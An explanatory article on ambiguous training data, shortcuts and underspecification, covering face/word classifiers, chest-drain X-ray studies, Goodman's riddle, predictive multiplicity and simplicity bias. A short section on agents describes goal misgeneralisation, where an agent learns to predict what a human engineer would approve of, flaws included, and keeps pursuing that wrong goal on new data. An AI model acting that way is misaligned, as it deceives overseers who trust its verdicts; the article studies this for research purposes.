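# Ambiguous training data and few-shot learning: when examples fit several rules

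## Attributes, labels and mixed cases

In machine learning, a set of labelled examples is ambiguous when two or more rules fit every example in it. Suppose someone trains a program to sort images into two classes, using a few hundred examples. Every image in the positive class shows a smiling face with the word HAPPY written across it, and every image in the negative class shows an unsmiling face with the word SAD. If the program then receives a smiling face marked SAD, the training examples do not determine which label it should give, because the expression matches the positive class and the word matches the negative class.

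The examples do not settle this. If the person wanted a detector of facial expressions, the right label is positive. If the person wanted a program that reads text, it is negative. Either purpose would have led to the same images with the same labels, so no amount of study of those images can reveal which one the person had in mind. (The example comes from HappyFaces, a collection of images that the company Aligned AI published as a benchmark for methods that deal with this problem.)

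A table of the two properties shows where the gap lies.

| | Word HAPPY | Word SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling face** | positive examples | no examples |
| **Unsmiling face** | no examples | negative examples |

An attribute is a property of an input that can take different values. Here the attributes are the face and the word. A rule is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. Each of the two rules here depends on a single attribute. The face rule labels an image positive if the face smiles, and the word rule labels it positive if the word is HAPPY. Images in the two filled cells are aligned cases, which have combinations of attribute values that occurred in training, and the two rules agree on them. Images in the two empty cells are mixed cases, which have combinations that never occurred in training, and the two rules always give them opposite labels.

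Two attributes are completely correlated when their values match in every training example, so either can be inferred from the other. This can happen unintentionally. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier that identifies the animal and one that identifies the background would both be perfect on this set. A cow in the desert is a mixed case.

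The intended rule is the one the labellers had in mind. A shortcut is an unintended rule that works on the training data but fails on mixed cases. Which rule is the shortcut depends on the labellers' purpose, so the word is a shortcut if they wanted to label expressions, and the face is a shortcut if they wanted to label text.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on the examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. It then shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the procedure many times.

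In the usual set-up the network outputs a probability for each label. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and the training loss is the average over all *n* examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input and y for its label. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

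Faces and words do not appear in this formula. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that the optimisation does not take into account which attribute is irrelevant. A network that computes either the face rule or the word rule with near certainty has a loss close to zero. The sum has no terms for mixed cases, so training does not directly constrain what the network does with them.

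A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. With two labels, it lies between 0.5 and 1. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if about nine in ten of its predictions at 0.9 are correct. Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores for any input into probabilities that add up to one. The network therefore returns a confidence for the smiling face marked SAD, and that confidence can be 0.99 even though the labels contain no information about that case.

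### What a held-out test measures

A low training loss might only mean that the network has memorised its examples. To check, developers set aside part of the labelled data before training, perhaps 200 of 1,000 images, and later measure the network's accuracy on this held-out set. A network that only memorised the other 800 will do badly.

The held-out images come from the same pool, however. If the pool has images in only two cells of the table, the held-out images can't fall in the other cells. Mixed cases have probability zero under the distribution from which the source data (the labelled training data) are sampled, so even a million held-out images would contain none. The face rule and the word rule therefore both score 100% on held-out images. Lee and colleagues make the general point that rules that are all nearly optimal on the source distribution can't be distinguished by a model's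 predictions on data from that distribution, whether or not the data were held out.

The test measures how well a model handles new images of the kinds it has already seen, but the target data, on which people will use the model, may also include mixed cases. Suppose that a share *m* of the target images is mixed and that the model has learned the wrong one of the two rules. Its accuracy is then 1 − *m*, because it gets every mixed image wrong. With one mixed image in ten, that is 90%, which looks respectable. Researchers therefore also compute accuracy separately for each group, which Ye and colleagues define as a pair of a label and an attribute value. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies, and here it would be zero.

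A well-known but probably untrue story describes a failure of this kind. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman quote Neil Fraser's 1998 version in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. In it, a team working for the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs and held back the rest, and the network got every picture right. On a new batch of photographs, its answers were random. Someone then noticed that all the original tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny day, so the network had learned the colour of the sky.

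In other versions, the network responds to the angle of the shadows or to how the film was developed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that compares many of these versions, concludes that the episode probably never happened. It traces the tale to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. A version printed in 1992, excerpted in *Detecting Tanks*, already uses the word "legend". Leask and colleagues later built such a classifier on purpose, using pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated its training images perfectly but lost that separation on images with less of the bias. They illustrate this with sample pictures and give no accuracy figure.

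### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

One documented case involves X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In this condition, air escapes from the lung, gathers around it inside the chest and presses it inward. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray, so many X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax show both the drain and the collapsed lung.

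*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The team then recorded which test images contained drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it (guessing gives 0.5). The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. This difference matters clinically because patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

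The drains may not account for all of that gap. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked a sample of the same collection's labels by eye and confirmed 90% of the pneumothorax labels overall, but only 60% where there was no drain. Wrong labels lower a model's measured score even when its output is correct. The review also found that in images with drains, the drain was often the only visible feature that could explain the label, probably because the treatment had worked.

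The collection's makers had labelled diseases but not drains. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, added drain labels by hand for about 3,500 of its pneumothorax images. Nobody could draw the two-by-two table for the X-rays until someone thought of the second attribute and recorded it. The faces didn't need this step because anyone can see both attributes.

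In the simplest version of this case, some pneumothorax patients have a drain and nobody without a pneumothorax has one. The test sets in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) follow this pattern. The paper's networks, trained on a different public collection called CheXpert, reached an AUC of 0.85 on pneumothorax cases with drains and 0.77 on those without. A one-sided table like this is less ambiguous than the table of faces and words because a minority of its examples, the patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, favour the intended rule. They contradict the rule "pneumothorax if there is a drain", so a model that follows this rule alone incurs training loss on them.

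Hospital data are messier still. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, give these counts for the test images of the National Institutes of Health collection:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 1,692 | 973 |
| **No pneumothorax** | 10,494 | 12,437 |

By these figures, 63% of the pneumothorax images and 46% of the others have a drain. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lung, which would explain why some appear without a pneumothorax. The drain labels in the second row may be unreliable because a network produced them. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images themselves, three were labelled "no drain" despite a visible drain. Still, all four cells contain examples, and the correlation is far from complete.

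Even a partial correlation can lead a network to rely on a shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, selected images from CheXpert so that 75% of the training images with a pneumothorax contained a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax did not. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images with only one of them. In about three pairs out of four, it gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. The test set had only 100 images, but the results are averages over ten training runs and the difference is very large. The images with only a drain or only a pneumothorax are not mixed cases in the strict sense, since a quarter of the training examples were of the same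 kinds. The network relied on the shortcut despite these counterexamples, which a completely correlated training set would not contain.

### Learning from a handful of examples

The networks in the X-ray studies learned from thousands of images. Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of labelled examples, which is possible because the model has already trained on a large amount of other data.

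A few-shot method can adapt a model to a support set, the few labelled examples that define the new task. The support set might be five smiling faces marked HAPPY and five unsmiling faces marked SAD. Some methods adjust the model's weights for a few steps on these ten images. Others leave the weights unchanged, use the model to turn each image into a list of numbers, and average the lists for each class. A new image then gets the label of the class whose average is closer to its own list.

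The other way is to put the examples in a prompt, the input that a user gives to a large language model. The user could write ten short descriptions of images, each followed by its label, and then an eleventh without a label. The model supplies the missing label by producing a probable continuation. Its weights don't change, and whatever it picks up about the task lasts only as long as the examples remain in its input. Because the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, its answer has a confidence too.

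The two-by-two table applies to a support set or a prompt just as it does to a large training set. If the ten examples fill only two of its cells, they do not determine the label of a smiling face marked SAD, but the model will still assign it one.

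## When examples leave the task undetermined

A smiling face marked SAD has no settled label because the face rule and the word rule both fit the training images. To make this exact, take a collection of rules $\mathcal{F}$ that a learner could return, for instance every function that a particular neural network can compute under some choice of weights. Write $L_S(f)$ for the average loss of a rule $f$ over the source distribution. Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as all the rules whose loss is at most a small number ε:

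$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_S(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

The set of rules that fit every example has an older name, the version space. The source data are ambiguous when rules in this set give different labels to target inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts methods from the early 1990s that narrow the version space by requesting labels for inputs on which its rules disagree.

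Suppose the loss is the share of inputs that a rule labels wrongly, and ε is 0.01. When two rules disagree about a binary label, one of them is wrong, so two rules in the set can disagree on at most 2% of source inputs. But they can disagree on every target input of a kind that the source distribution never produces.

Many differences between rules are harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore count two rules as one if they agree on every image in an unlabelled target set. If that set contains no mixed cases, the face rule and the word rule count as one, and nobody needs to choose between them.

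### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a rule can depend only on *k* attributes with two values each, which makes 2^*k* possible combinations. If all *k* attributes are completely correlated in the training examples, the examples cover two combinations and leave 2^*k* − 2 unseen. A rule that fits the examples can assign either label to each unseen combination, so 2^(2^*k* − 2) rules fit.

| Correlated attributes | Combinations | Empty cells | Rules that fit |
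|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 |

For the faces and words, the four rules that fit are the face rule, the word rule, a "both" rule (positive only if the face smiles and the word is HAPPY) and an "either" rule (positive if at least one of these holds). Most of the rules in the larger sets are ones few people would want. With three attributes, only three of the 64 rules depend on a single attribute. For any mixed case, exactly half of the rules that fit label the case positive and half label it negative, so a learner gets an answer only by giving some rules more weight than others.

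When attributes vary continuously, infinitely many rules can fit the examples. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with training examples on a plane that lie in two diagonally opposite quarters, one class in each. The vertical and horizontal lines through the centre both separate the classes, as does every line through the centre that crosses the two empty quarters.

Examples can leave the task undetermined even when two features aren't completely correlated. In the simplified chest-drain case, the only missing combination is a drain without a pneumothorax. The patients with a pneumothorax and no drain rule out "drain" and "disease and drain", which leaves "disease" and "disease or drain". These two rules differ only on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, such as those whose drain removes fluid, and "disease or drain" would raise a false alarm about them. Neither rule would miss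 an untreated pneumothorax, so this ambiguity alone can't explain the lower scores that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured on patients without drains.

### Chance and collection

Irrelevant attributes sometimes match the labels by chance. Suppose that each of *n* labelled examples has *m* attributes that have nothing to do with the task, each as random as the toss of a fair coin. A given attribute matches all *n* labels with probability 2^(−*n*), and it matches them in reverse, which is just as useful to a learner, with the same probability. The expected number of perfect matches is therefore

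$$m \cdot 2^{\,1-n}$$

For 1,000 attributes, this gives 125 expected matches with four examples, about 2 with ten, and 0.002 with twenty. Reducing the expected number to one takes about 1 + log₂ *m* examples, or 11 for a thousand attributes and 21 for a million.

These figures depend on which rules the learner can represent. If it can also compare two attributes of an example, whether they have the same value is like another fair coin flip. A thousand attributes form 499,500 pairs. About 976 of these comparisons match ten labels by chance, and about one matches twenty. Most real attributes, however, are not like fair coins. An attribute found in one image in ten would match five positive and five negative labels only about once in 85,000 tries.

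As examples are added, weaker chance associations disappear more slowly than perfect matches. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) trains networks on synthetic data with background noise that is independent of the labels, and notes that any finite sample still contains some association between the two. It measures this association by the average of label times noise, with the labels written as +1 and −1. For *n* examples, the typical size of that average is proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many examples, whereas one extra example is enough to halve the expected number of perfect matches.

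Attributes also match the labels because of how people collected the examples. Farmers keep cows on grass, and doctors put drains into patients who need them. If that process never produces an example where the attribute and the label differ, collecting more examples in the same way does not help. A rule based on a chance match fits the sample but has a high loss over the source distribution, so it falls outside the ε-optimal set and held-out images can reveal the problem. If the collection process ties the attribute to the label, the rule has a low loss over that distribution too and stays in the set. A few-shot task may have no held-out examples, so even a chance match can go unnoticed.

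Many collections lie between these extremes because they contain a few mixed cases, so a small sample can be ambiguous even when the full collection is not. If one image in a hundred is mixed, a random sample of ten images will include no mixed ones 90% of the time, and a sample of 300 will include none 5% of the time. Kina and Petersen built a much weaker correlation into their X-ray data, where a quarter of the images broke the pattern, but about 6% of ten-image samples would still contain no exception.

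### Why the labelled data cannot select a rule

The central argument has five steps:

1. The training loss depends on a rule only through its outputs on the training inputs.
2. In an ambiguous training set, two or more rules give the correct label to every training input but differ on mixed cases.
3. So the training loss can't separate these rules. If the collection process ties the attributes together, a test on held-out data from the same process can't separate them either.
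4. Training still ends with a network that assigns a label to every mixed case.
5. So something other than the labelled examples determined that label.

Step 1 holds for the loss in the previous section. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which can favour one rule over another. The penalty comes from the developers, not from the labels, so this is one way step 5 can come true.

Step 2 is an idealisation because it assumes that each attribute is enough by itself to determine the label. If some of the faces are blurred, a rule that reads the word on those images has a lower loss than one that depends on the face alone, so the labelled data favour it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the relevant features determine the label almost with certainty in many perception tasks, so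 the idealisation is often close to the truth. Even then, two trained networks will rarely have exactly equal losses. A network that gives the correct labels a probability of 0.999 has about a tenth of the loss of one that gives them 0.99. That gap reflects how far training has gone, since more training could bring either rule's loss closer to zero.

The "something other" in step 5 is the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the broader claim that logic alone does not connect any unseen case to a seen one, so every prediction depends on such a bias. The argument here would hold even for a learner that handled every new aligned case perfectly.

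Developers often train several models and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad warn in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that, without further assumptions, this accuracy is not a reliable guide to performance on data from a different distribution. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information the task requires.

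### Unlabelled images and larger collections

Unlabelled target images can show that smiling faces marked SAD exist, and therefore that the choice of rule matters, but they don't show which label those faces should get. Suppose that 30% of the target images have smiling faces and 60% have the word HAPPY. If the developer also knows that 30% of the target images are positive, the word rule must be wrong. But that last figure is information about labels, which nobody could get from the images alone. Other methods assume that images in the same cluster share a label. If the images cluster by expression, this favours the face rule, but only under that assumption.

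More labelled data will remove chance matches, as the formula shows, but it won't separate attributes that the collection process always ties together. Teney and colleagues conclude that larger datasets and networks can't by themselves supply the missing knowledge. A large enough collection from the web will probably include cows in deserts, though, and labels for those pictures would help because they are mixed cases. A few mixed cases collected on purpose could have the same effect.

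### Prior knowledge and Goodman's riddle

Prior knowledge is a better candidate. Most people who saw the cows on grass and the camels on sand would assume that the labels refer to the animals. The five steps allow for this, because knowledge of what people usually mean by a label is separate from the labelled examples. But a learner may lack that knowledge, or it may not apply to the task. Teney and colleagues note that a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background, while preferring colour or texture over shape makes sense for traffic signs.

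A more general answer is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes this principle, Occam's razor, as the cornerstone assumption of learning theory. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for it that he called the new riddle of induction.

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence, but they make conflicting predictions about any emerald first examined after *t*. In terms of the earlier tables, the date of examination is an attribute whose only value in the training data is "before *t*", so the cells for later dates are empty.

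"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied by defining a partner word, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the more complicated word, because it means grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that the two languages are symmetrical, so no feature of their grammar or meaning marks "green" as the better word for predictions. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts that the theory of computation does not solve the riddle, but adds that people who choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That is reasonable, but the wrong predictions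 can only be detected after *t*.

Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", successful or not, and this record of use gives "green" priority. That may be enough for emeralds, but it doesn't help with the faces, because "smiling" and "reads HAPPY" are both well entrenched. When the evidence supports two conflicting hypotheses and neither has better-entrenched terms, Goodman calls both nonprojectible. By this standard, the evidence doesn't justify a prediction from either rule about the faces.

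Goodman had also noticed a problem closer to complete correlation, which he called the constant companionship difficulty. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed a method for identifying qualities from the similarities between experiences. Goodman showed that if green only ever occurs with black, the method fails to find green.

Entrenchment is a fact about human language, and a neural network may divide up the world differently. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people find green things alike because noticing them was useful to their ancestors. Networks respond to some features that people can't recognise, which may be useful for prediction or may be artefacts. A rule that is simple for a network can therefore look as strange to a person as "grue" does. Philosophers still disagree about the riddle. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution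 to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a solution must deal with more than "grue", which Goodman meant only as the smallest example of a general problem.

The last objection is that there may be no intended rule to recover. The people who labelled the faces may never have thought about a smiling face marked SAD, or two of them may have had different rules in mind without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links Goodman's riddle to a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982, in which a person's past uses of a word fit several rules and it is unclear what makes one of them the rule the person meant. The five steps still hold, because none of them refers to an intended rule. But it no longer makes sense to call the network's answer a mistake until someone decides what the answer should be, which depends on what the network is used for. D'Amour and colleagues give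 the example of language tasks, where answering questions requires knowledge of the world, while a translation system may need to keep to what the text means.

### Label noise, partial correlation and multiplicity

Ambiguity differs from label noise, in which some labels are wrong or random. Every label in the set of faces is correct, so checking the labels would not remove the ambiguity. But a dataset can have both problems. Suppose the labels follow the face rule except for a random 5% that are wrong, and 1% of the images are mixed. The face rule then disagrees with 5% of the labels and the word rule with 5.9%. A large sample can reveal that difference, but a developer who accepts any rule with an error rate below 6% would accept both.

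The usual definition of a spurious correlation includes much more than complete correlation. *UNMASK* (2026) counts any case where knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health meet this definition. Pedersen and colleagues found a pneumothorax in 14% of test images with a drain, compared with 10% of all test images. Some training methods give extra weight to the exceptions to such a correlation. These methods have thousands of exceptions to use in the X-rays, but none when the attributes are completely correlated.

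Statisticians have long known that many different models can be about equally accurate. They call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose error on test data is within ε of a chosen reference model's error. When models in the set give different predictions for the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the Rashomon effect is widespread in noisy tasks, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

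The noise matters because it allows accurate models to disagree. If two models are each right about 70% of people, they can disagree on as many as 60%, since each can be wrong about a different 30%. If both are always right, they can't disagree at all on data of that kind. This is true of the face rule and the word rule, which disagree only on mixed cases. Teney and colleagues likewise distinguish predictive multiplicity, which concerns conflicting predictions on the source distribution, from their own work, which concerns predictions outside it.

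According to earlier work reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), predictions vary most near decision boundaries, where a model is close to switching from one label to the other. But a mixed case can be far from the boundary of every rule that fits. For example, the smiling face marked SAD may show a very clear smile and a very clear word.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" more broadly, to cover any difference in behaviour between equally accurate models that matters in context, including differences in their explanations. In this sense, a face network and a word network differ even on aligned images, because a method that highlights the pixels behind a prediction would mark the mouth for the face network and the letters for the word network.

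### Underspecified pipelines

D'Amour and colleagues gave the problem its current name in machine learning, underspecification. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure that turns training data into a model) underspecified if it could return many models with about the same loss on held-out data from the source distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, *x* + *y* = 2 has infinitely many solutions, so a procedure that must return one has to choose it on some other basis.

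D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, in which the unintended rule is the most accurate one on the source data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark the lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have drawn on information that the photograph does not contain. If so, the most accurate rule on the source data would have to use the ink, and choosing carefully among equally accurate rules would not avoid it. In an underspecified case, a good rule is as accurate on the source data as any other, but the pipeline may return a different one. D'Amour and colleagues link underspecification to a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference that means some combinations of values, such as the empty cells in the earlier tables, have no chance of appearing in the data.

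They test for underspecification by training the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed, and checking whether the models diverge on specially designed inputs. Divergence is good evidence that the source data did not fully determine the task. Agreement is weaker evidence that it did, because a pipeline strongly biased toward words could return the word rule on every run even if its training images were just as ambiguous. Their definition concerns what a pipeline could return, whereas the definition at the start of this section concerns which rules fit the examples.

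Teney and colleagues tried to quantify underspecification. They consider the largest group of models that all have low loss on the training and held-out data, but of which any two disagree on nearly all inputs from outside the source distribution. The degree of underspecification is this group's share of all possible models. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for tasks with two labels. Three models can't all disagree with one another about a yes-or-no question, so the group never contains more than two distinct sets of predictions. Counting the ways to fill the empty cells avoids this limitation, but someone must list the attributes first.

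### Agents and ambiguous goals

The same problem arises for agents, which are systems that take actions and receive a score for the results. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it using policies and utility functions. A policy specifies what the agent does for each observation. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution that occurs in training. The two utility functions correspond to the two rules, and new distributions correspond to mixed cases.

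One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies get a perfect score in training. They differ in a mixed case, where the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, so it is incorrect but the engineer would call it correct.

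Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about environments that are ambiguous between the developers' utility function and a very different one. If a training method could produce any agent whose policy is optimal in training, then in such an environment it could produce an agent that remains fully capable on new distributions but maximises the wrong function there, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. This is because an agent that maximises the wrong function everywhere also behaves optimally in training by the developers' standard, so the method could produce it.

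A companion theorem covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every optimal agent predicts the engineer's verdict, including the errors. As with the ink on the skin lesions, the feedback now rewards the unintended goal. With a perfect engineer, the feedback rewards both goals equally, and the lemma shows only that the wrong one is possible. The lemma assumes a training method that could return any of the optimal agents, and it assigns no probabilities to them. A real training method has an inductive bias, which could make the wrong goal either rare or the usual result.

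## Which rule a trained network follows

When several rules fit the training examples, training still produces a single network, which D'Amour and colleagues call "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the set of equally accurate ones. The choice may be arbitrary in any of three senses: the labels don't favor one rule over another, the training procedure isn't guided by what the designers wanted, or the outcome varies from run to run. In the last case, another seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights) could have produced a network with a different rule.

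The labels in an ambiguous training set do not support the face rule over the word rule, and the designers' intention affects training only if they have built it into the network or the loss. Training can still produce the same rule every time. For example, if a program settled every tie in favour of the brighter attribute, anyone who knew how it worked could predict its answers, even though neither the labels nor the designers' intention favoured that choice. Training again with new seeds therefore exposes the ambiguity only if the outcome varies.

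### A model with two weights

A very small model can show both kinds of outcome. Suppose it receives two numbers for each image. The first, $x_1$, is *a* if the face smiles and −*a* if it doesn't. The second, $x_2$, is *b* if the word is HAPPY and −*b* if it is SAD, where *a* and *b* are positive. The model computes a weighted sum, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, called the score. It then converts the score to a probability of the positive label, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, so it labels an image positive when the score is above zero. This is logistic regression without an intercept, the constant term in the score.

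The training set consists of the point (*a*, *b*) with a positive label and the point (−*a*, −*b*) with a negative one. Both have the same loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = w_1a + w_2b$. The gradient, which tells the computer how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,(a, b)$$

Every gradient lies along the direction (*a*, *b*), so training can move the weights only along that line. Any pair of weights is the sum of a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it:

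$$(w_1, w_2) = c\,(a, b) + d\,(b, -a)$$

Training changes *c* and never changes *d*, which keeps the value it had at the start. The seed alone fixes *d*. On the training images *d* cancels out, since $m = c(a^2+b^2)$, so the loss gives no information about it. The smiling face marked SAD is the point (*a*, −*b*), and its score is

$$c\,(a^2 - b^2) + 2abd$$

Increasing *c* always lowers the loss, so *c* keeps growing throughout training. If *a* and *b* differ, the first term eventually outweighs the second, and the model follows the face when *a* is larger and the word when *b* is larger, whatever the seed. If they are equal, the first term is zero and the sign of *d* determines the label, so half of all seeds lead to each answer.

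Real training stops at some point. The table shows how often the model follows the word when the face is the larger attribute and training stops once the model gives the correct training labels a probability of 0.99. The initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 or 1, and *b* is 1.

| Size of the face attribute, *a* | Runs that follow the word, small initial weights | Runs that follow the word, large initial weights |
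|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.2% | 38% |
| 1.5 | almost none | 14% |
| 2 | almost none | 6% |

With small initial weights, a difference of 10% in scale is enough to make nearly all runs agree. But their agreement is no evidence for the face rule. If someone recorded the words as 4 and −4 instead of 1 and −1, the same images with the same labels would produce the word rule almost every time. (The size of the score also sets the model's confidence, which is the subject of the next section.)

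The simulated epidemic in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a similar case. Early case counts show how fast infections grow, which depends on the transmission rate and on how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two give the same growth rate. The fitted pair depended on the starting guess for the infectious period, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

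### A drain that only some patients have

The chest drain needs a different code because a patient either has one or doesn't. The first number is 1 if the lung looks collapsed and −1 if it looks normal. The second is 1 if the patient has a drain and 0 if not. As in the simplified case earlier, only patients with a pneumothorax have drains.

Only images with a drain change the drain's weight, because in other images the model multiplies that weight by zero. The images with drains all have positive labels, and the model's probability for the positive label is always below 1, so the weight rises at every step. This happens even though the state of the lung is enough to label every image correctly.

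The weight on the lung rises faster because every image contributes to it. Suppose that half of the images show a pneumothorax, that 80% of those contain a drain, and that both weights start at zero. Images with drains are then 40% of the total, and the drain's weight never exceeds 40% of the lung's. Solving the equations numerically for small steps shows that the drain's weight is about a quarter of the lung's when the model is 99% confident about images without drains, and just under a fifth when the lung's weight reaches 10. For a patient with a drain and a normal lung, the score is the drain's weight minus the lung's. This stays negative, so the model gives the right label.

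In the long run, the weight on the drain becomes negligible relative to the weight on the lung. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that gradient training of linear networks leads to the maximum-margin classifier whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Here the nearest examples are patients without drains, and weight on the drain does not move the boundary away from them, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the drain. Training approaches this classifier extremely slowly because each further increase in the lung's weight takes many more steps than the last.

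This conclusion depends on the disease being equally visible in patients with and without drains. Suppose the lung value is *e* instead of 1 in patients with drains. The maximum-margin weights on lung and drain are in the ratio 1 to 1 − *e*. If treatment has halved the visible sign (*e* = 0.5), the drain has half the lung's weight. If treatment has made the lung look normal (*e* = −1), the drain has twice the lung's weight, and the model labels everyone with a drain positive. Oakden-Rayner's review of images with drains suggests that real X-rays may resemble this last case.

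### Simple and complex attributes

In the two-weight model, one attribute has an advantage over the other only if it is larger. A neural network has to extract attributes from its input, and some take more computation to extract than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple rules, and Shah and colleagues designed data to measure it.

In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, each number in the input is an attribute. A linear attribute is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a slab attribute, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four cuts. Either kind can determine every label by itself. To see which one a trained network uses, they scrambled an attribute by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples, which breaks its connection with the label. In one test, the data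 had one linear attribute and 249 slab attributes. Scrambling all 249 slabs made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, while scrambling the linear attribute reduced its performance to chance. Networks trained without the linear attribute reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

They also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on a linear attribute, an attribute with three bands, and random noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the banded attribute have hardly moved from their initial values, and the weights on the linear attribute are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. This is probably because one class lies at 0 on the banded attribute and the other at both −1 and 1, so the attribute averages zero in both classes and gives a nearly linear network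 no signal in the first few steps. The theorem holds even if the banded attribute separates the classes by a much wider gap. The two-weight model would follow the attribute with the wider gap, so it leaves out an important part of what makes an attribute easy for a network to learn.

Shah and colleagues joined images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) so that every picture in one class had a zero above a car and every picture in the other had a one above a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect on their scores. One of the four designs, trained on the photographs alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

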